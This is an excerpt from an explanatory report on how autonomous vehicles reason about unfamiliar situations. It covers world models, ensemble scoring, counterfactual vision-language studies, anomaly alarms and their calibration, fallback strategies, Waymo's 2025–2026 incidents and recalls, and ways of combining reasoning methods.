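New road shapes can also cause trouble. *See Tomorrow, Act Today* (2026) describes failures of a planner called ForeSight. In one, on a fast and very winding road, the world model's predictions were accurate at first but failed as the curves became tighter. In another, the model correctly predicted a turn and the scene after it, but the planner didn't make good use of the prediction.

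The same researchers ran ForeSight with two world models, Vista and Epona. On nuScenes recordings, the average path error was almost the same, at 0.64 metres with Vista and 0.62 with Epona. The collision rate was 0.27% with Vista and 0.18% with Epona, so comparing path error alone would have missed most of the difference.

Some evidence from simulation is more encouraging. *Ego-centric Learning of Communicative World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained a world model on about 150 metres of four-lane road in the CARLA simulator, then tested it on a two-lane road and a crossroads. The paper reports that the model handled both with no loss of overall performance. However, the new roads were in the same simulator, so cars presumably steered and braked as before, which they wouldn't in a flood.

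The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends judging a driving world model by whether it helps the planner choose safer paths, including in rare scenarios and changed conditions. Realistic video isn't enough, because it can still show the wrong outcome, such as a car safely crossing a puddle that is actually a metre deep.

### Scoring plans pessimistically

Using several models can protect a planner against one model's mistakes. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) does this with an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task. Each network learned from a different random sample of the same recordings, so their outputs should be similar for familiar scenes and may differ for unfamiliar ones.

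Each network scores a plan by how likely an expert driver would be to follow it, and the planner then combines the scores. Here is an invented example for a car that has never encountered a roundabout.

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | 9 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Against the traffic | 1 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Round with the traffic | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

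The car would drive over the island if it used only the first network, and go the wrong way if it used only the second. Ranking the plans by either their average or their lowest score leads to the safe plan. If the second network also gave driving over the island a 9, that plan's average would rise to 6.3 and averaging would choose it, but ranking by lowest score would still rule it out.

Filos and colleagues trained the networks in one simulated town and tested them on CARNOVEL, a set of closed-loop tasks in CARLA that include features the town lacked. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the car reached its destination without an infraction.

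| Task | One network | Ensemble, highest score | Ensemble, average score | Ensemble, lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74 | 69 | 84 | 87 |
| Hills | 70 | 75 | 98 | 88 |
| Roundabouts | 20 | 6 | 38 | 42 |
| Busy town | 47 | 51 | 65 | 63 |

The optimistic version ranked each plan by the highest score any network gave it, so an error in one network could lead the planner to choose a bad plan. On roundabouts it succeeded in 3 trials out of 50, compared with 21 for the pessimistic version. An ensemble is therefore useful only if the planner combines the scores sensibly.

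Averaging did about as well as pessimism overall. Some of the gains are uncertain, particularly on unusual turns, where the margins of error are more than ten percentage points. Even the best version failed on 58% of the roundabout trials. In the busy town, a rival system with direct access to the simulator's true state scored 65.5%, slightly better than either ensemble (averaging scored 64.5%), but it scored only 3% on unusual turns.

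The researchers also tried choosing from a fixed library of 64 plans taken from the training drives. This was 20 times faster and worked just as well in familiar scenes, but they found it useless in unfamiliar ones. A roundabout may require a path that isn't in the library, so no scoring rule could select it.

These networks judge whether a plan looks like expert driving and don't predict its outcome. If every network has learned only from dry roads, all of them may give a high score to driving straight into a flood, and the lowest score will be high too. The same limit applies to an ensemble of world models that all leave out buoyancy. Pessimism helps when at least one model recognises the danger. (Disagreement between the models can also serve as an alarm, which the next section covers.)

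### Predicting consequences in words

A vision-language model can also describe what an action would lead to, without generating a video. In *OmniDrive*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) built a training set for this from nuScenes recordings. They simulated typical manoeuvres, such as turning left or accelerating, in recorded scenes. A program checked whether the car would hit something, leave the road or run a red light. GPT-4 then turned the results into questions and answers about, for example, what would happen if the car accelerated and turned left.

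Adding this material to the training of the Omni-L model reduced its collision rate from 3.22% to 1.90% in an open-loop test on nuScenes. Its score on the DriveLM questions rose from 53 to 56, but a general collection of images and text raised it to 57, so the questions about consequences may not have caused the gain.

The collision test also can't show much about whether a model understands the scene. Omni-L had a collision rate of 0.35% when it received information about the car's own motion, while a small network that received the car's motion but no camera images scored 0.37% on the same test.

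Wang and colleagues also measured how accurately Omni-L predicted consequences. Of the manoeuvres it described as safe, 72% were safe according to the reference answers. It identified 71% of the collisions, but only 34% of its collision warnings were right. A planner that relied on these answers would accept many unsafe manoeuvres and reject many harmless ones, even in scenes from the dataset the model was trained on. The reference answers are also limited because the simulated manoeuvres don't account for how other road users would react.

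### Counterfactual VLA

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual VLA*, trained a model to check its own plan. The model first writes the plan as a timed list of manoeuvres for the next 6.4 seconds, such as accelerating, then keeping speed in the same lane. It can then briefly describe what is wrong with the plan and revise the list before producing a path. In one example, the model detects a pedestrian crossing and changes its plan to slowing down and waiting.

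To create the training examples, Peng and colleagues ran an earlier version of the model twice on each recorded scene, once with its own list of manoeuvres and once with a list that matched the human driver's path. They kept scenes in which the model's own list led to an error of more than half a metre and the matching list reduced it. They then used a larger vision-language model to explain why the first plan was worse than the driver's and how to change it. This produced about 200,000 examples.

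Peng and colleagues see an advantage in having the model criticise its own plan, because an external world model can reject a plan without improving the reasoning behind it. However, the procedure does not check whether the predicted consequences are true. The larger model is given the human driver's plan when it writes its explanation, so the smaller one may learn to imitate criticism without learning to predict outcomes.

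The model's path error was 17.6% lower than that of a version that output only a path. The paper gives two figures for the improvement in safety, 20.5% and 14.7%, which match different comparisons in its results. The share of paths with a collision fell by 20.5%, from 2.44% for the path-only version to 1.94% after a second round of training. The 14.7% figure matches the drop from 2.24%, for a version that listed manoeuvres without criticising them, to 1.91% after the first round of training.

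Further comparisons make it less clear that the criticism is the cause. The model produces six paths for each scene, and the table shows the error in metres of the closest path and the average error of all six.

| Version | Closest of six | Average of six |
|---|---|---|
| Lists manoeuvres, no criticism | 0.841 | 1.622 |
| Retrained on the difficult scenes, no criticism | 0.791 | 1.504 |
| Counterfactual VLA, first round | 0.765 | 1.561 |
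| The same model, prevented from criticising | 0.790 | 1.489 |
| The same model, forced to criticise every plan | 0.932 | 2.114 |

About two thirds of the improvement in the closest path came from retraining on the difficult scenes, without any criticism. Judged by the average instead, retraining alone did better than the first round of Counterfactual VLA, and the model did best when it wasn't allowed to criticise its plan. A second round of training brought the average down to 1.503. The average is probably more relevant to driving, because the closest path gives too favourable a picture, as with Alpamayo-R1's six paths.

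When self-criticism was optional, the model criticised its plan in 15% of scenes, mostly difficult ones. When the researchers made it criticise every plan, it performed worse than the path-only version. Selective use evidently matters, but so does how well the model detects that a plan needs reconsidering, which it may do less reliably in unfamiliar scenes. This was an open-loop test on NVIDIA's own recordings, so it doesn't show how the model would handle new kinds of event.

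### Does counterfactual text improve the decision?

Oh and Lee used dashcam videos of accidents and normal driving to test the effect of including a counterfactual question. They trained two versions of each of five open vision-language models. Both versions indicated whether there was an accident and whether the ego vehicle was involved, described the scene, and chose to stop, slow down or keep going. One version also generated a counterfactual question and answer before its decision. For example, the question might be what would have happened if a pedestrian hadn't ignored a signal, and the answer might be that there would have been no collision.

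The training set had 6,661 videos and the test set 1,344. The scores below are the percentage of correct first answers for each type of video, without and with the counterfactual text.

| Model | Stop | Slow down | Keep going |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 20.4 → 26.2 | 29.2 → 24.9 | 78.0 → 67.2 |
| InternVL2-2B | 17.3 → 26.5 | 22.8 → 26.2 | 83.2 → 78.8 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 20.1 → 27.8 | 25.4 → 27.4 | 74.3 → 73.8 |
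| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.7 → 45.7 | 38.2 → 36.7 | 59.3 → 45.1 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 16.9 → 30.0 | 26.7 → 30.0 | 69.7 → 53.8 |

All five models stopped more often when they should have, but kept going less often when they should have. A quarter of the test videos called for stopping, a quarter for slowing down and half for keeping going. Overall accuracy, calculated from these proportions, rose by one or two percentage points for two models and fell by one to five for the other three. Every model scored between 42% and 53%, with or without the text, whereas always answering "keep going" would score 50%.

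More stopping could still be worthwhile if a missed stop is much worse than a needless one. The flood example set the loss at 100 for failing to stop and 4 for stopping unnecessarily. With those losses, Qwen's extra correct stops would outweigh its extra needless ones if more than about 2.3% of decisions required a stop (leaving aside cases where it should slow down). In the test set, 25% of decisions required one, but emergencies are much rarer on real roads. Designers could also make a model more cautious by changing its decision threshold, without any counterfactual text.

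Oh and Lee measured needless caution directly by training Qwen with three methods and running it on videos of normal driving. The versions with counterfactual text stopped or slowed down in 61% to 69% of the videos, compared with 12% to 25% for those without. Two of the training methods used reinforcement learning, so rewarding correct decisions didn't remove the bias. The bias also persisted when they removed a reward for stopping correctly, although the difference in Qwen's Stop score shrank from 24.0 to 17.7 points.

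To test whether writing about accidents makes a model overly sensitive to hazards, Oh and Lee inserted either hazard-related or neutral text into the normal videos. The models with counterfactual training reacted more strongly to the neutral text. The training format might explain this, because a model could learn from it to associate safe-sounding text with stopping. In accident videos, the counterfactual answer describes a drive without a collision, and the decision to stop or slow down often follows. In normal videos, the answer describes an imagined collision, and the decision to keep going follows.

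The researchers then tested whether the models based their decisions on the cause of the accident. In video from before the collision, they masked the object that caused it, an irrelevant object or part of the background. People changed their decisions far more often when the cause was hidden than when something else was, but most of the models didn't. With counterfactual text and ordinary training, Qwen changed its decision in 52% of cases when the cause was hidden, 55% when an irrelevant object was and 52% when part of the background was. Without the text, all three figures were about 46%.

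These rates are so high that some of the changes may be random. Running the models twice on the same unmasked video would show how many. Even so, a model that had identified the cause should have changed its output more when the cause was masked. Maps of which image regions influenced the models' words were also much the same with and without counterfactual training.

Oh and Lee used OmniDrive's data to check whether the effect extends to planned paths in ordinary driving. In scenes where the human driver moved at least half a metre sideways, the model trained without the counterfactual material did so 18.9% of the time, and the model trained with it did so 5.6% of the time. Most nuScenes driving is straight, so a model that rarely steers can still have a low average error. This could account for part of OmniDrive's reported improvement. However, even the model trained without the counterfactual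 material steered far too rarely, so it is a poor stand-in for a good planner.

The labels are another source of uncertainty. A larger vision-language model generated them, and human reviewers who checked 100 videos found serious errors in 14. Oh and Lee report the same pattern in the remaining 86, but InternVL2-1B's Stop score fell there instead of rising. That subset seems to include only about nine videos that called for stopping, so a single answer changes the score by about 11 points.

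The models are also small (1 to 7 billion parameters), and Oh and Lee caution that the results may not apply to closed or specialised models. They did not test Counterfactual VLA, which critiques its own plan in a minority of scenes, whereas their models wrote about an alternative past for every video. According to both studies, making a model write such text every time can worsen its decisions. It is still unknown whether Counterfactual VLA responds to the actual cause of a danger, but the masking test could check this directly.

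## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and falling back safely

A car doesn't have to solve every unfamiliar situation. If it detects in time that its usual decision may be wrong, it can use a fallback, such as slowing down, stopping in a safe place or asking a person for help. Each method of reasoning can supply a signal that triggers the fallback, but each signal misses some situations.

### Warning signals and their gaps

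A case-based system detects an unfamiliar scene by its distance from the nearest stored case, and the car raises an alarm when that distance exceeds a threshold. This should work for a scene that looks like nothing in the case base, such as a street covered in foam. It can miss a junction where the traffic lights have lost power, because dark lamps change only a few pixels and the case base contains many similar junctions with working lights. It could also raise a needless alarm at an unusual sunset.

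A rule-based system can raise an alarm when no rule applies or when two rules call for opposite actions. Programmers can easily disable the first alarm by accident. The five-line program for a green light ends with a rule that stops the car whenever the program can't show that it should proceed, so some rule always applies and the alarm is never raised. Neither alarm catches a situation in which a single rule applies and is wrong. Suppose an officer signals the car to stop, and a lorry then hides the officer. If perception reports only what is visible now, the stop signal is no longer among the program's facts, the green-light rule applies without conflict, and the car goes.

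Disagreement among predictions is a third signal. Networks trained on different samples, like those in Filos and colleagues' ensemble, should disagree more in unfamiliar scenes. Engineers can separate this disagreement from ordinary uncertainty by averaging the networks' predictions, measuring the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the result, and subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions. At a fork, for example, the car ahead may be equally likely to go left or right. If two networks both give each direction 50%, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each network's own prediction. The difference is zero, so it doesn't suggest that the scene is unfamiliar. If one network is certain of left and the other is certain of right, the averaged prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0, so the difference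 is 1 bit, all of it due to disagreement.

Networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. In a traffic break, a police car weaves slowly across every lane of a freeway to hold back traffic. If no training drive included a traffic break, every network might predict that the police car will finish its lane change and leave a gap.

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) proposes using a language model to spot familiar objects in misleading combinations, such as a truck carrying traffic lights or a billboard with a picture of a stop sign. An object detector lists what is in the scene, and the language model assesses whether anything on the list could make the car respond wrongly.

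Large language models are slow, so *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) divides the job between two models. A fast detector uses a language model to convert each observation into a list of numbers, then compares it with the lists for earlier, ordinary observations, which is another way of measuring the distance to the nearest case. If the detector raises an alarm, a larger model decides whether a fallback is necessary. While the larger model runs, the planner chooses only movements that keep the possible fallbacks open. The fast detector did better than GPT models that reasoned about the scene in words.

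A language model that relies on a description of the scene can miss whatever the description leaves out. For example, "a freeway with a row of cones beside the lane" sounds ordinary even if the car is on the wrong side of the cones.

### Conformal calibration

A distance or a degree of disagreement becomes an alarm only above some threshold. Conformal calibration is a way to choose the threshold so that false alarms stay below a target rate. Engineers collect ordinary scenes that they didn't use in training and calculate the warning score of each. With n scenes and a target rate of α, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the score at position k as the threshold:

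k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 999 scenes and a target of 1%, k is 990. If the next ordinary scene comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%.

This argument holds even if the scores are random numbers, so the guarantee doesn't cover how many unfamiliar scenes the car will detect.

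The guarantee also weakens when new scenes differ from the calibration scenes. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector in dry weather, and 5% of later driving is in heavy rain, which always pushes the score over the threshold. If the car can drive well in rain, these alarms are false, and the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%. In general, the rate can rise by as much as the share of new driving that is unlike anything in the calibration data.

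Even when conditions stay the same, the 1% is an average. If a tenth of the driving is at night, the figure could be 0.5% by day and 5.5% at night. Consecutive video frames are also nearly identical, so a thousand frames from one drive provide much less information than a thousand separate scenes.

If engineers have recordings of failures, they can instead set the threshold to limit missed warnings. Suppose they have 19 failures and set the threshold at the lowest score among them. The next failure would be missed only if it scored lower than all 19, and the chance of that is 1 in 20. This holds only if the next failure is of the same sort as the first 19, which engineers can't assume in an unfamiliar situation.

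### Why most alarms are false

Unfamiliar scenes are so rare that most alarms from even a good detector will be false. Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary scenes. The table shows what would happen over a million scenes.

| Scene | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

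Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 106. If the detector assessed a new scene every ten seconds, a 15-minute trip would involve 90 assessments and an average of 0.9 false alarms. Waymo's half a million trips a week would then produce about 450,000 false alarms.

For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Requiring two such detectors to agree would almost achieve this if their errors were independent, but the pair would catch only 90% of unfamiliar scenes. However, rain or glare may set off both detectors at once.

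The system in Kimbrell and colleagues' test with animals on a simulated road made the opposite trade-off, raising no false alarms but missing most of the frames that contained animals. Even with no false alarms, a test would need about 30,000 independent ordinary scenes to establish with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000.

How much false alarms matter depends on how the car responds. If only 1 alarm in 106 is right, a response is worthwhile only when the harm it prevents in that one case is more than 106 times the harm it causes each time. Easing off the accelerator may well be worthwhile, but an emergency stop on a freeway probably isn't.

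### Slowing, stopping, pulling over and rerouting

Slowing down is usually the least disruptive fallback. At a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, halving the speed from 13 to 6.5 metres per second cuts the braking distance from 14.1 metres to 3.5. The lower speed also gives the car more time to collect sensor readings. Waymo's recall report on construction zones, published by NHTSA, describes a software update that reduces speed when the car detects that it may be in such a zone. This response is suitable when the car is uncertain about the hazard. But slowing isn't enough if the car then continues into the hazard, as the San Antonio robotaxi did.

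Stopping in the lane is safe only if the drivers behind can stop too. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 27 metres to stop from 25 mph, but about 114 metres from 65 mph. If a robotaxi stops just beyond a freeway bend where drivers can see only 80 metres ahead, this driver will hit it at 65 mph unless they can steer around it.

A car that stops on a city street can endanger other people. When a Waymo stopped on flooded Oak Street in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, other drivers had to "veer into deeper water" to get past, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

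Pulling over clears the lane if there is space at the kerb, but the car still needs a way to continue. A passenger crossing San Francisco that morning said his Waymo pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half as it met one flooded street after another. Rerouting works better when only one road is blocked, and it may conflict with other restrictions. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what happens if a police diversion leads a robotaxi onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive.

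A company can also withdraw its whole fleet, which keeps the cars out of the water but leaves passengers without a service. On 18 November, Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, a spokesperson told CBS News Bay Area. It suspended the service shortly after 11 a.m., when cars were already blocking streets. San Francisco's mayor counted at least five immobilised Waymos, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). Before the next storms, the company suspended its service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, the Los Angeles Times reported.

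### Asking a person for help

Autonomous vehicles generally stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025). San Francisco's power cut on 20 December 2025 showed how this can fail. A substation fire left about 30% of the city without power, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

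*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is roughly one for every four or five dark signals crossed, although a car could stop more than once and some may have stopped away from dark signals. People had to retrieve Waymo vehicles by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

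Waymo had a rule for dark traffic signals, so a single one was a familiar situation. Having so many cars meet one at the same time was unusual, and a detector that assesses only one car's surroundings can't recognise that pattern.

Such a surge can quickly overwhelm remote staff. Suppose one person supports 20 cars, and each car normally asks for help once an hour. If each request takes a minute, that person has 20 minutes of work an hour. If every car then asks every five minutes, the work rises to 240 minutes an hour, and the backlog grows by three hours of work every hour. These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for its fleet. Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argued in Insurance Journal's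 *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure there is a backup.

More staff wouldn't solve every problem. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection can't request help. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each request separately. During the November flood, three specialists spent half an hour trying to move just one Waymo into the right-hand lane, according to Slashdot's excerpts.

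Waymo has since introduced a way to tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars can cross dark junctions without contacting remote staff. This shortens the queue for remote staff but also removes a human check. Waymo says police officers had to direct traffic by hand during the earlier power cut. A car should not treat a junction as a four-way stop when an officer is directing traffic there, so it has to detect and obey the officer without help.

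In April 2026, California adopted rules that require autonomous vehicle companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced the rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local officials can also restrict autonomous vehicles' access to certain areas during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*.

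### An officer out of sight

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls that each appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer but then temporarily lost sight of them (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

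*Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, from the car-enthusiast website AutoSpies, gives the most detailed description of the filing. On 8 May, the car stopped when an officer waved for it to stop. Cross traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

A crash report that Waymo submitted to NHTSA probably describes the same event, although the public version withholds the exact day. According to the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic. It drove on after the cross traffic cleared, then collided with a car that an officer had sent into the junction. Nobody reported an injury. The form records that the Waymo was within its operational design domain, so the existing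 limits on where and when it could drive would not have prevented the crash.

The warning signals might not have helped, because the scene in front of the car looked like a clear junction. The evidence that something was wrong had appeared a few seconds earlier. Suchan and colleagues' method keeps a cyclist in the description of the scene while the cyclist is hidden. The car could similarly remember the officer's instruction and treat it as valid until an officer gives a new one. If it can't tell whether the instruction still applies, it could keep waiting and ask for help.

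Waymo's cars have also stopped for school buses and then proceeded before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm, as Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cause may have been different, but here too the car's first response was correct. Most of the violations NHTSA is now examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times.

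Waymo finished updating its cars for hand signals on 6 November, six months after the crash.

### Closed lanes, before and after a fix

Waymo's other November recall, over closed freeway lanes, concerned a problem the company had already tried to fix. In Phoenix in April, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on six occasions, according to Waymo's report on its earlier recall, published by NHTSA. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles.

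According to the report, the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better detection would help with the first fault. With the second, a car might have detected the cones correctly and still driven between them, as with the flood in San Antonio. The seven events on one day also illustrate a risk specific to fleets. All the cars run much the same software, so one car's mistake can recur wherever conditions are similar.

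Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority, and Waymo also expanded what remote staff could do if a car entered one. But the cars had 11 more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to Rivers' account of the new recall documents. The update didn't solve the problem, and we can't tell whether it reduced the error rate without knowing how many closed lanes the cars encountered before and after it.

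California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, in The Straits Times, lists among the DMV's reasons that three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November and that a Waymo tried to get past police cars during a traffic break the next day. *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, from CBS News, reports that the incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrective measures. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems.

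Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break. He used common sense to infer that an officer weaving across the road with flashing lights probably didn't want to be overtaken, so he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. A robotaxi could use the same cautious default without knowing what a traffic break is.

Waymo has since stopped using freeways throughout the US while it works on a remedy for closed lanes.

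### Crash rates and unfamiliar situations

According to Rivers, Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. This is company data, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites the newspaper's analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. The number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but Waymo had also put more cars on the road.

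A low average crash rate is good evidence about ordinary driving, which accounts for most of the miles, but weak evidence about unfamiliar situations. Waymo's rate of serious crashes per mile is 0.05 times the human average. Suppose that 1 mile in 10,000 involves an unfamiliar situation. Waymo's rate in those miles could then be anywhere from zero, if none of its serious crashes happened there, to 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 times the human average, if all of them did.

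The average also leaves out much of what went wrong in 2025 and 2026. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents, so they don't count as crashes, and neither does a stalled car that delays an ambulance.

Fallbacks can also affect the average crash rate. When Waymo suspends its service before a storm, its cars drive no miles in the flood, while human drivers who stay on the road do. Suspending service may be a sensible way to prevent crashes, but the average doesn't show how well the cars would have driven in the water. It would be useful to compare the error rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers at the same closed lanes, floods and junctions where traffic is directed by hand.

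## Combining the three kinds of reasoning

A fallback gives the car time, but the car still has to decide what to do next. Combining case-based, commonsense and hypothetical reasoning could catch some of the mistakes each would make alone. How many it catches depends on how engineers connect the methods and whether the methods share a source of error.

### Four ways to connect the methods

Engineers can run the methods in sequence, each using the output of the one before. At a flooded road, the system would first retrieve a past case, made up of a scene, an action and an outcome. Commonsense reasoning would then list what the differences between that scene and the current one could mean, such as a shallow puddle or a flooded dip. Finally, a world model would predict the outcome of each action under each possibility.

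In a sequence, later steps build on earlier mistakes. If each of three steps independently goes wrong 10% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the sequence fails 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time.

*Planning Automated Driving with Accident Experience Referencing and Common-sense Inferencing* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes part of such a sequence. One program compares the current scene with US crash records and outputs a possible type of crash and the event that would trigger it. A language model trained on everyday events then infers whether the scene is heading towards that event. When the researchers entered "a ball is rolling at the intersection", one of the inferences was that a car hits a person. This took five to six seconds on an ordinary computer, which they acknowledge is too slow for driving.

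They tested the first program on 322,950 crash records not used to train it. It separated severe crashes from minor ones with 92% accuracy, though always answering "severe" would score 80%. The records cover only crashes, not uneventful drives, so the program could learn how severe a crash would be but not how likely one is.

Voting is another way to combine the methods. Each method proposes an action from a shared list, and the car takes the action proposed most often. The designers have to decide what the car does in a tie, such as when one method proposes driving on, another creeping forward and another stopping.

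With a veto, one method plans a path and another can only accept or reject it. Woven Planet, a Toyota subsidiary, used written rules this way in its 2021 system SafetyNet to filter paths from a learned planner. Qiu and colleagues report that this reduced collisions by 95%. A rejection doesn't provide another path, so the system must always have a fallback ready.

A fast planner can drive continuously while a slower reasoner runs in parallel. The reasoner receives the scene and returns advice, such as a lower speed or an instruction to treat the lane as blocked. The scene may be several seconds old by the time the advice arrives, so the advice needs a time stamp.

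### What a combination can gain

Suppose the car can either stop or drive on, and each of the three methods chooses wrongly 10% of the time. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two methods are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

The three methods' errors are unlikely to be independent, because all three usually get their description of the scene from the same perception system. Suppose each method is wrong 10% of the time, and half of those errors come from a shared perception failure, such as labelling deep water as a puddle. This failure makes all three methods wrong at once 5% of the time. In the remaining 95% of cases, each method is wrong about 5.3% of the time, so the majority is wrong about 0.8% of the time if these other errors are independent. The vote is therefore wrong 5% + 0.95 × 0.8% ≈ 5.8% of the time, about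 twice as often as if all errors were independent.

The next table also covers a system in which any one of the methods can make the car stop.

| Decision rule | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| One method alone is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote is wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Any method can stop the car: fails to stop when it should | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Any method can stop the car: stops when it shouldn't | 27.1% | 19.2% |

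If the methods make errors independently, letting any one of them stop the car almost eliminates missed dangers, but the car also stops needlessly in more than a quarter of harmless situations. If the methods share errors, the car still misses 5% of the dangers, because none of them triggers a stop when they all receive the same wrong description.

Improving the methods separately therefore has a limited effect. If engineers halved the errors that the methods don't share, the vote would still be wrong 5.2% of the time. If they instead kept each method's total error rate at 10% but reduced the shared portion of those errors from half to a tenth, the vote would be wrong 3.3% of the time. One way to reduce shared errors is to give the methods different evidence, such as a map of dips in the road for one and the movements of traffic ahead for another. A perception system that misjudges the depth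 of water may still detect that every car in front is turning round.

### Turning a stored case into a hypothetical one

A system whose case base contains only puddles can still help a car prepare for a flood by changing a stored case so that the puddle is deeper. The idea comes from HYPO, a legal program developed in the 1980s. *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2006) describes how HYPO created hypothetical cases by changing real ones along "dimensions", which are features that strengthen or weaken one side's argument as they change. In a trade secret dispute, for example, one dimension is how many times the company had disclosed the secret, since more disclosures weaken its claim.

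In driving, water depth could be a dimension. The system could take a case in which a car safely crossed 5 centimetres of water, increase only the depth in steps, and have a world model predict the outcome each time. Suppose the prediction changes from safe to unsafe at 25 centimetres. If the car can only establish that the water ahead is between 5 and 50 centimetres deep, it has no good reason to reuse the 5-centimetre case, however similar the two scenes look. This addresses the main weakness of similarity scores, which can be high even when a decisive feature is unknown. But the method works only if someone has included depth among the dimensions and the world model correctly predicts how deep water affects a car.

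HYPO also selected the best cases for each side of a dispute. A planner could similarly retrieve the closest case in which crossing went well and the closest in which it went badly. That way, a dozen stored cases of puddles couldn't outweigh the only case of a flood just by outnumbering it.

One of HYPO's successors, CABARET, switched between reasoning from cases and reasoning from written rules. When a situation met all but one of a rule's conditions, CABARET could use past cases to argue that the remaining condition was met or wasn't necessary. This could help a car when a water main bursts on a dry day. Suppose the car has a rule to avoid a dip in the road if there is water in it and heavy rain has fallen. The rain condition isn't met, but a stored case of a flood without rain would be grounds for applying the rule anyway. Rissland and colleagues are writing about legal argument, where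 there is time to construct arguments for both sides, but a car would need to do most of this work in advance.

### The cognitive processor and GM's patents

A patent application, *Cognitive Processor Feedforward and Feedback Integration in Autonomous Systems* (2020), describes a more elaborate combination. Several "hypothesizer" modules predict the path of each nearby road user. One may use basic physics, another a neural network and another logical rules. A resolver then selects the most likely prediction for each road user, or merges several. Modules called deciders use these predictions to propose paths for the car, and a second resolver chooses among them. Another module simulates what would happen if the car followed the chosen path, and the hypothesizers use the result in their next predictions.

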